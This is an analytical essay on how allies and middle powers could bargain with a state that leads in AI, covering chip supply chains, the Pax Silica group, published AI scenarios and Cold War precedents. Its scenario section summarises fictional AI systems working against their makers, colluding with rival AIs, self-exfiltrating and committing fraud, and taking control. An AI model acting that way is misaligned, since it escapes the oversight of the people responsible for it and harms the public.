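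Even a state with a strong claim may find that no court can hear it. The United States could take its complaint about pollution from the Trail smelter to a tribunal because Canada had agreed to arbitration. Nobody made the Soviet Union compensate British sheep farmers for their losses from Chernobyl fallout. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a middle power usually needs their consent to sue them there.

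A country can more easily enforce its laws against a foreign company that has customers or property there. Australia, for example, can threaten OpenAI with fines as long as OpenAI wants to do business there. If the fines exceeded the value of the Australian market, OpenAI could leave, but its AI agents in California could still reach Australian websites.

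## What the leading state needs from its allies, and for how long

An ally's influence over the leading state, like Australia's over OpenAI, lasts only as long as the leader wants something it can't easily get elsewhere. The United States now wants a great deal from its allies. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* quotes an official statement: "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone." SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI of any kind.

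Most of the evidence concerns the United States because, unlike China, it has many allies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Business Standard that Washington already has a coalition, while Beijing still has to court other countries to build one.

### What allies supply

According to the think tank CEPA, the founding members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, mostly qualified because they host a chokepoint. Japan, for example, has chipmaking chemicals and optics, and Australia has minerals. The table lists the main things allies supply and how long each would take to replace. The times are rough guesses based on similar projects, and they assume a country that starts now and relies on human engineers.

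| What the US needs | Main suppliers and share | Time to replace | What the US can withhold | Likely effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 10 years or more | Light sources from San Diego | Much shorter, if AI can rediscover ASML's know-how |
| Leading AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all | 5–10 years | Chipmaking tools, design software, orders, military protection | Somewhat shorter; chips worth more |
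| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 80% | 3–5 years | Chipmaking tools, orders, military protection | Somewhat shorter; memory worth more |
| Photoresists (light-sensitive chemicals for printing circuits) | Japanese firms, about 90% | 2–5 years | Orders, military protection | Shorter, since AI can search for new formulas |
| Minerals from outside China | Australia and others, small shares | About 10 years for a new mine | Investment, guaranteed purchases | Little change; minerals worth more |
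| Land and power for data centres | Many countries | 2–5 years | Chips and frontier access | Little change; sites worth more |
| Bases and listening posts | The host country only | Often impossible | Military protection | Little change, though satellites may replace some posts |

ASML joined an American research programme on its newest kind of lithography in 1999, and chipmakers began using the resulting machines for mass production about 20 years later. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. That was quick because TSMC already knew how to make the chips. The factory reduces American dependence on Taiwan's territory, but not on a Taiwanese company.

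A supplier with a large market share can sometimes be replaced quickly. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea bought almost entirely from Japanese firms. By January 2020 a South Korean company, Soulbrain, could produce one of them, high-purity hydrogen fluoride, in large quantities. The most advanced photoresists were much harder to replace, and South Korean chipmakers kept buying them from Japanese suppliers. Japan lost some of its leverage within six months because the controls had given South Korea a reason to find substitutes.

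The United States can also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, and Washington claims authority over many foreign products that contain American technology. But if Washington cut off the light sources to punish a Dutch embargo, ASML couldn't finish new machines for anyone, including American chipmakers. The American parts are therefore more useful for stopping Dutch sales to China than for forcing the Netherlands to sell to the United States. To force those sales, Washington would do better to threaten Dutch access to AI models, intelligence or military protection, which ASML doesn't need to build its machines.

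A Dutch embargo would also take time to have an effect, since existing machines would keep working until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML could provide. The machines' mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, so Germany would also have a say. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power.

Countries without a chokepoint can offer land, energy or minerals. The Philippines plans a 4,000-acre industrial hub for electronics in New Clark City, which would be the first site developed among Pax Silica's members. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes the campaign against the hub, including claims that it would displace farming and fishing communities. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and this year signed a deal involving Nvidia for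 up to $10 billion of investment in a "data centre valley". These sites are valuable partly because Americans object to having data centres near their homes, and better AI would not necessarily change that.

China's dominance in minerals makes other sources more valuable. China accounts for about 60 per cent of rare-earth mining, 90 per cent of processing and 94 per cent of permanent-magnet production, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. It has suspended other mineral controls only until 10 January 2027.

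Allies also supply money and customers. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, both in exchange for lower tariffs. Alphabet and Microsoft each earn about half their revenue abroad.

Diplomatic support matters most when the United States wants to deny something to China. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions would have achieved much less if Japan and the Netherlands had not adopted their own the following year, because Chinese factories could have bought from Tokyo Electron and ASML instead.

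Of the things allies provide, military sites are the hardest to compare with anything on the market. The joint station at Pine Gap in central Australia controls American satellites that are out of sight of the American mainland. Fylingdales in Yorkshire has a radar that scans for missiles aimed at Britain or the United States. Okinawa puts American aircraft within easy reach of Taiwan, and Guam is too far away to replace it, whatever is built there.

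### How AI could change replacement times

AI would speed up research and design more than mining or construction, at least until robots improve. Suppose replacing ASML takes ten years, with six spent on research and design and four on building factories, making precision parts and testing. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, the total would fall to 4.6 years. With the same speedup, a new mine that takes ten years, including one for surveys and design, would still take 9.1. The time needed to replace ASML would fall by more than half, but the time needed to replace the mine would fall by less than a tenth, so its owner would keep more of its protection.

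This is a problem for the Netherlands, because its chokepoint consists largely of accumulated knowledge. But the split of six years and four is invented, and ASML's knowledge may depend more on physical work than it seems to. An AI could learn the theory of polishing a mirror to within a fraction of a nanometre and still need years of failed attempts to do it.

An ally's leverage could rise for some years before it collapsed, even as the replacement time fell, because AI could make each month of delay more damaging. If the chips the United States would miss in a month became three times as valuable, losing 4.6 years' worth would be a 38 per cent greater loss than losing ten years' worth is now.

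Allies that supply skilled labour are in a weaker position than those that supply machines or minerals. If an AI can write software or analyse data as well as an engineer in Bangalore or London, the leader can replace the engineer as soon as it has spare computing power. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) warns that, for the same reason, moving into skilled digital work may not help poorer countries. Scientists who run physical experiments would remain useful to the leader for longer.

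Foreign capital would probably be most useful early on, while companies are borrowing to build data centres and power stations. Once AI was profitable enough to pay for its own expansion, the leader could do without foreign capital. The same is true of foreign customers if they are needed mainly to pay for research. Land and electricity should hold their value better, because a larger AI industry needs more of both. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, has explained its broader scope in similar terms. Lokmat Times reported his view that leadership in AI depends on computing power, energy, data centres and reliable logistics as well as advanced chips.

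### What the leader is trying to win

Which of these assets matters most depends on what the leader wants AI for. Leicht distinguishes governments by whether they seek military superiority, economic dominance, or a bloc of aligned countries.

A government preparing for war with AI weapons would share its models only with a few trusted partners. It would care about chips, bases and intelligence, and very little about customers. Leicht thinks a middle power would need to be indispensable and secure. It would have to protect its data centres against spies, enforce export controls, and keep model parameters from leaking. He compares such partners with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Australia would do well here. Spain has a larger economy but offers the American military less that it can't get elsewhere, so it might receive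 only older models.

If the leader wants market share, it will treat AI more like oil, selling widely and trying to influence buyers by adjusting supply and prices without cutting them off completely. A middle power then needs only enough income to pay for chips and models, and it could earn that income from data, natural resources or manufacturing. It could also buy from both superpowers, as India has often tried to do. Leicht considers this the most stable arrangement, and probably a fairly equal one.

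A leader building a bloc would attach political conditions to its exports. Leicht's examples are the Biden administration's framework for controlling the spread of AI chips, and China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Countries would receive access in exchange for providing resources or manufacturing capacity and keeping the other superpower out. Even a country with no chokepoint would have something to offer, because the leader would benefit from keeping it out of the rival bloc. In June 2026, according to TheNote's *EU Joins US-Led Pax Silica*, Helberg praised what new members would bring to Pax Silica, mentioning the size of the EU's market, German industry and Dutch chipmaking equipment, but also Greece's location.

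Leicht thinks middle powers would face the most difficulty if the United States restricted access to its models for military reasons while China offered cheap or open ones to gain friends and customers. Aligning with Washington would be expensive, but a country that chose Beijing to save money could give up a capability it later needed for its own defence.

American policy mixes all these aims. Helberg has described official policy as doing "whatever it takes to win the AI race", which leaves open what winning means. Washington withdrew a planned rule on chip exports in 2026, which a former official attributed to differing views within the administration on how to dominate AI (Freifeld, *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips*). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that European governments signed up in June to secure America's supply chains while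 the White House was restricting their access to the best American models.

These aims can conflict. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* reports that Chinese models' share of use by American companies on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, rose from about 11 per cent before February 2026 to over 30 per cent, peaking at 46 per cent. It attributes part of the increase to the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and at least one company, Lindy, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the controls. But the comparison starts four months before the controls, so lower prices may explain most of the increase. If Washington's goal is market share, it needs foreign customers, and they could also switch to Chinese models.

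### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the main American attempt to organise these exchanges. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India signed in February 2026, and the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands were among ten new partners in June. By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories. Another document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35, but signing it is largely symbolic.

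The founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, contains few firm obligations. Signatories agree to encourage joint projects in areas from minerals to frontier models, cooperate on screening foreign investment, and coordinate enforcement of their rules on sensitive technology. They also "seek to" build only networks free from the control of "countries of concern". The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and CEPA calls the commitments vague.

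The promise that matters most to middle powers is that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Yet Washington made no exception for signatories when it restricted Anthropic's models six months later. Members do get access to shared investment opportunities, which may be worth having, but they have no guarantee of access to frontier AI.

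*Pax Silica Declaration*, a version on the Lithuanian government's website, is milder than the original. It refers to "excessive" rather than "coercive" dependencies and omits the countries of concern. Governments that trade heavily with China would find it easier to sign, but Washington would have less to cite if they later cooperated with Beijing.

Neither version forbids members to join another group. In August 2026, however, Reuters obtained a draft American letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and described the declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, and Reuters could not determine when the State Department would send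 it or whether the wording would change first. By October the department was making much the same demand in public.

The obvious rival to Pax Silica is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both. According to AI Central, there is no formal contradiction in this, because Pax Silica mostly covers physical supplies while the Chinese group deals with standards, training and regulation. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is also considering joining the Chinese organisation. It would be a harder case for Washington, which would lose more by expelling Singapore than by expelling Kazakhstan.

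Exclusive membership would not by itself stop members from using Chinese AI. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan to accept cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk work. The Saudi company Humain has built a platform on a Chinese open model, while Saudi Arabia buys chips from Nvidia. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned whether countries should bet on Trump policies that might not last.

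The November declaration was an attempt to make Pax Silica more practical. Its ten signatories agreed to set up five working groups, on subjects including supply chains, security and AI adoption. India and Qatar took part, but the Netherlands, which has the chokepoint that would take longest to replace, did not.

### Abandonment and entrapment

A middle power can't solve its problem just by moving closer to the United States. The political scientist Glenn Snyder explained why in a 1984 article on alliances. Allies fear abandonment, in which a partner leaves or fails to help when needed. They also fear entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a conflict over interests they don't share. Showing loyalty makes abandonment less likely but encourages the partner to take risks, while an ally that keeps its distance is less likely to be entrapped but gives the partner less reason to help.

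American forces in Okinawa make it harder for Washington to stay out of an attack on Japan, but they also make Japan a likely target if China and the United States fight over Taiwan. AI creates similar economic dilemmas for allies. The Dutch company ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales to China, so the Netherlands loses business each time export controls tighten, in a contest it did not start. If it refused to cooperate, it might lose American goodwill when it next needed access to frontier AI.

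The leading state has both fears too. Washington worries that partners will build their economies on Chinese models, or let restricted chips pass through to China. An ally could also draw it into a war, for example if Taiwan took a risk because it expected American protection.

Snyder argued that the balance between these fears depended heavily on how much each ally needed the other. Taiwan's chip industry gives the United States a reason to defend the island, which some Taiwanese call their "silicon shield". If TSMC's Arizona factories eventually made most of the chips the United States needed, that reason would weaken, but Taiwan would need protection as much as ever. A large AI lead could make many alliances more one-sided in this way at once, because the leading state would have less to fear if its allies abandoned it.

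### Whether allies would become dispensable

A decisive lead would make the leading state less dependent on its allies, though not independent of them. If a quarrel with a supplier set American progress back by a year while China's continued, the United States would fall behind, because its present lead is only about six and a half months. With a five-year lead, it would still be four years ahead and could use the time to build a replacement for the supplier. It would also worry less about a supplier selling to China.

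But the lead would not immediately give the state new machines, mines or islands. American AI developers would probably have achieved it using Taiwanese chips made with Dutch machines, and would want many more of those chips to run their new AI. On the guesses above, ASML might remain hard to replace for several years after AI took over the research, and bases could remain so for longer. Allies would be easiest to do without if robots could also speed up construction and manufacturing.

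A powerful state might also prefer to take what it needs from an ally rather than pay for it. The United States has had a defence agreement covering Greenland since 1951 and keeps a base there, yet President Trump has repeatedly demanded ownership of the island. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that he believed his tactics would nudge Canada, Greenland and Ukraine into sharing minerals and other inputs for AI. Territory that is valuable to a much stronger state can attract threats as well as good offers, especially if its owner has no nuclear weapons.

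Others expect rivalry with China to keep allies necessary. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, argued in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to maintain its global position. In the same article, Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, warned that China could make countries dependent on its AI by supplying models and infrastructure at little or no cost, as Huawei did with telecoms. As long as China can do this, the United States has a reason to make those countries a better offer.

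The end of the Cold War is some evidence for this view. The United States had more than 300,000 troops in Europe in the late 1980s and about 100,000 by the mid-1990s. It left its large bases in the Philippines in 1992, after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty and Washington decided not to push harder to keep them. But the United States kept its main alliances and NATO took in new members, so allies still had value after the loss of a rival, though less than before.

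Rivalry protects allies as a group much better than it protects any one of them. The United States may need chemicals from somewhere outside China, but it doesn't need Japan's if South Korea can make them. Pax Silica is partly meant to expand trusted production and remove single points of failure, which for Washington include a Dutch monopoly. Each new supplier strengthens the group against China but makes the existing suppliers easier to replace. Brookings argues that middle powers can preserve some choice collectively, but they would have to avoid undercutting one another.

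Rivalry also gives allies fewer alternatives. Japan needs American protection more when China is more dangerous, so it can't credibly threaten to leave the alliance. For countries farther from China, cheap Chinese models are a more realistic alternative, but Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best ones. If it goes ahead, Washington will face less competition even though the rivalry is just as intense.

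If the United States gained a decisive lead, China could no longer contest American power, and allies would lose most of the protection they get from the rivalry between the two. For example, the United States would have less use for a base on Okinawa, which is close to Taiwan, if it no longer expected China to attack.

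## How published AI scenarios depict allies and bystanders

Several groups have written out, year by year, how one country or company might get far ahead in AI. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research, and has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written in Brussels, describes five scenarios, also with two endings each. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, where about 30 Canadian officials, researchers and people from industry discussed sketches of the world in 2030.

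None of these stories is evidence that its events are likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and colleagues aim for accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but they compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. The Ottawa organisers deliberately chose extreme cases that governments tend to neglect. The scenarios can show which assumptions leave other states able to act.

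| Ending (where written) | Who leads, and how | What allies know | What they are offered | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (US) | OpenBrain, by automating research; its AI later colludes with China's | Very little until a leak in October 2027 | Obsolete models | Demand a pause and fail; humanity dies in 2030 |
| Slowdown (US) | OpenBrain, after replacing a dangerous model | The same | Foreign aid and membership of a US-controlled world government | Demand a pause, later join |
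| Bright Winter (Belgium) | Nobody for long, because progress slows | About as much as anyone | Cheap open models | Adopt AI gradually |
| Decentralised Mayhem (Belgium) | American companies, briefly | About as much as anyone | Open models that criminals also use | Build joint cyber defences |
| Agent Economy (Belgium) | Three American companies | What is on sale | Paid services | The story stays in the US |
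| Silicon Blackmail (Belgium) | Three American companies | What is on sale | Continued service if the EU weakens its rules | The EU gives in |
| Licensed Utopia (Belgium) | US and China, under a treaty | The danger, after a public accident | A share of licence fees and an AI tax | Fund safety research, sign and vote |
| Unstable Pause (Belgium) | US and China, under a bilateral deal | Little about the best models | No access to them | Study older models |
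| Hot War (Belgium) | US, through a secret state project | What their spies find | American products, under threat of withdrawal | Try to mediate; some are hit by missiles |
| Multipolar World (Belgium) | US, until a nuclear standoff | The same, then what auditors see | Permission to build advanced AI | The EU mediates and inspects |
| Cognitive Revolution (Belgium) | American and Chinese companies, almost level | Early word of a Chinese release | Open models | Adopt AI and lose control of events |
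| Loss of Control (Belgium) | The AI systems themselves | The truth, too late | Protected enclaves | Nothing that works |
| Hyperpower, American (Canada) | One company or the government, by self-improving AI | That the system exists | Paid access to a limited version | Proposed: sanctions, prior agreements |
| Hyperpower, Chinese (Canada) | China, by the same route | Possibly nothing until too late | Perhaps an open version | Proposed: joint diplomatic pressure |

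### Allies find out late

In *AI 2027*, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and in May Britain still doesn't know about its successor. OpenBrain has agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only release to outside customers as deployment, so the agreement doesn't cover its best model, which it uses internally.

In AI 2027, the public learns from a leaked memo in October that the newest model may be working against its makers. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. However, a committee of American officials and company executives decides whether to pause, and in the scenario's "race" ending it votes 6–4 to continue.

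In Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race scenario, which leads to either Hot War or Multipolar World, the United States has a secret project to build military AI, known to about 200 people. Here too, China finds out quickly and European intelligence services find out later, around the time Washington, without warning the EU, blocks European companies from selling chipmaking equipment to China. When the president of the European Commission hints at the project in a speech, the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements.

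A rival could quite plausibly know more than an ally, since it would spy harder and have fewer scruples about stealing a model. An ally that relied on early access to commercial releases would be badly placed. Unstable Pause depicts the same problem under a treaty in which the United States and China agree not to release their most capable models to the public. Safety institutes in other countries can therefore test their ideas only on older models, which may be too simple to hide deceptive behaviour. Allies would need access to the models in use inside the companies, which a rule about releases would not give them.

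The Ottawa participants thought the public would know about an American superintelligence but were less sure about a Chinese one. Some suggested that Beijing might keep it secret, and that other countries would notice only as China came to dominate medicine, technology and trade.

### What the leader chooses to share

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the fullest account in these works of one state winning outright. OpenBrain shuts down its dangerous model and builds a safer one. By 2030 the United States has won, and other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but that the United States obviously controls. Basic incomes and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries. Nothing obliges the Americans to pay for this, and if the few people who control the AI had been less generous, allies could not have changed their minds.

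In Licensed Utopia, a treaty requires companies that want to build advanced AI to pay a licence fee and a 25 per cent AI tax, and the treaty states divide the money according to population and development needs. This formula would favour India far more than Canada. The states also vote on how capable the models may become, and raising the limit takes a supermajority. Özcan and colleagues never explain why the two countries that own the technology accept these terms, but the reason seems to be fear. In late 2027, an American AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through fraud, before its developer and the US military shut it down.

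The two Hyperpower discussions in Ottawa assumed the same technology, which its owner could control, but the owner was American in one and Chinese in the other. Participants expected an American owner to sell access while keeping the most advanced and dangerous uses for itself. Some called the Chinese version "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit of it.

The difference came from the participants' trust in the United States as an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping "to be on their good side" when the United States developed superintelligence. Such a change was plausible, since President Trump was then saying that Canada should become the 51st American state. Cass-Beggs and da Mota put much less weight on goodwill. They argue that even citizens of established democracies might be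 safer if several military powers jointly controlled a superintelligence, because each could retaliate if another tried to seize it.

Private companies can also exploit dependence. Silicon Blackmail depicts three American firms that have about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI by 2027. When the EU tries to restrict how they use data, they jointly threaten to leave, and the EU drops most of its proposal. They then make the same threat to American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Hosting a frontier company therefore does not guarantee that a government can control it.

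Competition might weaken such threats. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. A foreign buyer could then switch suppliers, unless the three companies worked together, as they do in Silicon Blackmail, or the US government restricted them all.

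### What other states manage to do

Allies do best in these stories when both superpowers need a third party. In Multipolar World, China surrounds Taiwan with warships and threatens nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI programmes. The two agree to a truce that neither can verify, so the EU and several neutral countries supply auditors for data centres and chip factories. Each new crisis gives the auditors more authority. The EU then argues that it can't monitor AI it doesn't understand, and wins permission to develop its own advanced systems, with the superpowers jointly supervising its supply chain.

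Inspecting other countries' computers brings these large gains only after a nuclear standoff. A month before the blockade, Britain and India tried to get the two sides to negotiate a pause on military AI, but Washington refused because nobody could verify it. An ally that wanted to be an inspector would do well to develop verification methods before a crisis.

An accident gives other countries another chance to influence AI policy. Before Nova escapes, Britain and Canada host a summit on AI security and other G7 members ask Washington for more information, with little success. Afterwards, governments agree to set up a Global AI Security Institute in London, and the European Commission promises 35 per cent of the computing power in its new data centres for safety research. The decision in 2029 to restrict new models is still a bargain between the American and Chinese presidents.

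Almost no one in these scenarios tries to use the chip supply chain as leverage over the United States. Özcan and colleagues list Dutch lithography machines among the chokepoints, yet Europe never threatens to withhold them, even after Washington dictates where they may be sold. Taiwan's chip industry makes it a target, and its main factories are destroyed in Hot War. A scenario in which the Netherlands withheld lithography spare parts to gain access to American models would be at least as believable as one in which the superpowers let Europe inspect their data centres.

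### How speed and open models change the outcome

In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain uses AI to triple the pace of its research on algorithms by January 2027. Even if the pace rose no further, OpenBrain would make three years of ordinary progress while an ally spent one year negotiating. The pace keeps rising, and AI surpasses people at every task by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues think these developments could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

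The treaty in Licensed Utopia comes four years after Nova's escape. Allies would have time for it at the slowest of those speeds, but at the pace in *AI 2027* it would come three years too late. That may be why Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, now wants to slow the pace. A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, through a deal among all major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would advance together. The plan is a recommendation, and it describes the present course as a much faster race.

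Open models can stop a lead from becoming decisive even if progress is fast. In the Take-off scenario, which precedes Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, a Chinese company publishes models that are only months behind the American ones. Europe gives up on building its own champion and concentrates on adoption. By late 2028, Washington has largely given up hope of a decisive advantage. The Chinese company consults EU officials before its next release because both prefer openness to American dominance.

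The drawback of open models is that anyone can use them. Terrorists remove the safeguards from one and make a virus, which they release at an international airport. Cancelled flights and a lockdown contain the outbreak. Open models therefore make middle powers less dependent but more exposed to attack, and in this story Europe accepts that risk until it is nearly too late.

None of the ten Brussels endings leaves a single state with a lasting and uncontested lead. China catches up, steals a model or threatens war first, or else companies or AI systems end up in charge. This gap is notable because the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents the same five scenarios, warns that concentrated control of AI threatens the sovereignty of others, "the EU in particular". The Ottawa sketches do assume such a lead, and in them the leader uses its AI to sabotage everyone else's,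 so nothing useful spreads.

### Whose story it is

American writers mostly use allies to show that the world is alarmed. Writers in Brussels give Europe its own storyline, including quarrels over where to build data centres and attempts to hedge by moving closer to China. Canadian writers ask what their government should do next. Those who write for European or Canadian officials have an incentive to give those officials a role, so the greater influence of middle powers in their work may be partly wishful thinking.

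The scenarios also overlook countries. Özcan and colleagues mention Japan only as the site of American bases hit by missiles, and they omit South Korea despite its memory chip industry. *Agent Economy* barely covers life outside the United States. These omissions may only be a way to keep the stories readable. *AI 2027* also reduces China's AI industry to one leading company, and readers wouldn't take that as a prediction that the others will disappear.

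Agreement between scenarios is weak evidence, as are their shared omissions, because the writers draw on the same few ideas. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs settle their differences by building a joint successor, which then wipes out humanity. *Loss of Control*, published three months later, also has rival AIs build a joint successor, but that one spares some people and keeps them in comfort.

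## Finlandization, protectorates and client states as models

Most of the scenarios contain little detail about how a dominated country would be governed. History provides more, because many states have stayed formally independent while a much stronger state made some of their decisions. A client state depends on its patron for its main choices in security or foreign policy. A protectorate has handed over its defence, and often its diplomacy, by treaty.

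In international relations, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. They credit the idea to Maurizio Tinnirello and give it only one sentence, since their paper is about the dangers of racing. Hendrycks and colleagues say, almost as briefly, that such a state could reshape world affairs on its own terms.

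### How one state gets authority over another

Lake (2009) argues in *Regional hierarchy* that hierarchy between states is already common. The world has no government, but one state can still have authority over another. The stronger state provides order, which includes protection from attack and some assurance that others will respect property and keep agreements. In exchange, the weaker state accepts the stronger one's right to give it certain commands.

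Lake measures hierarchy by how many of the weaker state's actions the stronger one may regulate. In a sphere of influence, the stronger state can only forbid alliances or trade with rival great powers. In a protectorate, it runs large parts of security policy, and in an empire it runs nearly everything. To measure security hierarchy, Lake uses the number of American troops relative to a country's population and the number of its allies that are not also American allies. By these measures, Panama was the country most subordinate to the United States in 1995.

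Lake found that subordinate states spend a significantly smaller share of their income on defence. They also trade more, and the dominant state is more likely to help them in a crisis. But they tend to follow it into wars, as nearly all of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars.

Lake's theory depends on consent. A weaker state that thinks the bargain worthwhile will obey most orders without being threatened. A leader that ruled only by fear would have to enforce each demand, so its ability to rule without consent would depend heavily on whether AI made enforcement easy. Lake's data cover only the United States from 1950 to 2000, and are a poor guide to a leader that doesn't need consent.

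Control of foreign policy, security and domestic affairs can come separately:

| Case | Foreign policy | Security | Domestic affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1948–1991 | Neutral, but careful not to offend Moscow | Own army; talks with Moscow if Germany threatened | Free elections, with Soviet pressure over who governed |
| Cuba, 1902–1934 | No treaties that might impair its independence | American bases and a right to intervene | Limits on debt; American troops to keep order |
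| Pacific states in free association, since 1986 | Mostly their own | American control | Their own, with American conditions on aid |

### Finland

"Finlandization" means accommodating a powerful neighbour to keep one's independence. West German conservatives popularised the word in the late 1960s to warn against Willy Brandt's policy of better relations with the East. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a history of the idea, finds that the term reflected their anxieties more than Finland's actual situation.

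Finland had lost two wars against the Soviet Union by 1944. In early 1948, as communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, Moscow asked Finland for a treaty nearly identical to those it had forced on its satellites. President Juho Paasikivi brought troops into Helsinki in response to rumours of a coup and negotiated for better terms, according to the Library of Congress series Country Studies. Finland agreed to resist any attack by Germany or its allies through Finnish territory, if necessary with Soviet help, which the two governments would first have to negotiate. Moscow got no new bases, and both sides promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, as the Greymouth Evening Star's *Finns Conclude Defence Pact with Russia* (1948) reported.

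The promise of non-interference did not last. In 1958 the Soviet Union recalled its ambassador because it disliked a new Finnish government led by Social Democrats. President Urho Kekkonen withdrew his party from the coalition, and the government fell. A decade earlier, Paasikivi had kept a Social Democratic government in office despite constant Soviet criticism. Kekkonen might therefore have been able to do the same, though tension over Berlin was greater by then.

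On 30 October 1961, soon after East Germany built the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union asked Finland for military consultations under the treaty. Finland's presidential election was less than three months away, and the Soviets disliked Kekkonen's opponent, Olavi Honka. Kekkonen dissolved parliament, flew to Novosibirsk and spent three days with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who withdrew the request. Honka gave up his candidacy and Kekkonen won.

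A Finnish government history, Finland Abroad's *Centennial Story of Finland Part 6*, calls this a personal triumph. Some historians suspect Kekkonen asked Moscow to stage the crisis so he could solve it, and others deny it. Either way, he benefited from seeming to be the only Finn the Soviets trusted. In 1973 parliament extended his term without an election.

By the 1970s, Finns were censoring themselves. A leading publisher turned down Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, though it had published an earlier book of his in 1963. The Soviet invasion of 1939 became taboo, and schools taught that Finnish independence had been a gift from Lenin. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* blames the Finns for most of this, because their leaders rarely tested what Moscow would tolerate. When they did set limits, the Soviets backed down, as when Finland refused requests for joint military exercises in 1974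 and 1978.

Finland also kept its market economy and competitive elections, and more than 70 per cent of its trade was with non-communist countries, according to Country Studies. It signed a free-trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1973, and placated Moscow by signing a largely useless agreement with the Soviet trading bloc. The Soviet Union had already returned its naval base at Porkkala in 1955, long before the 50-year lease ended, in exchange for a 20-year extension of the treaty (JKPaasikivi.fi's *Paasikivi in Moscow*).

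Historians disagree about what restrained the Soviets. Service, in *Putin only has himself to blame for the end of Finlandisation*, writes that Stalin thought another invasion would be more trouble than it was worth after the humiliations of the Winter War of 1939–1940. Another common explanation is that he did not want to offend the United States. Rieber (1995), in *Zhdanov in Finland*, sees some truth in both explanations but points out that other brave peoples came under Soviet rule and that Stalin often offended the United States elsewhere.

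Paasikivi's explanation was that Finland was peripheral to the Soviet Union's main interests in Central Europe. If he was right, Finland is a better model for countries the AI leader doesn't much need than for those it does. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage over an AI leader than Finland had over Stalin, but for the same reason the leader would care more about controlling them.

### Cuba

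The United States occupied Cuba after defeating Spain in 1898. It had promised not to annex the island, but in 1901 Congress passed the Platt Amendment, which set conditions for ending the occupation. Cuba could not make a treaty that impaired its independence or borrow more than its ordinary revenues could repay, according to the text in Teaching American History's *The Platt Amendment*. It had to provide land for American naval bases. The United States could also intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty", as quoted by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

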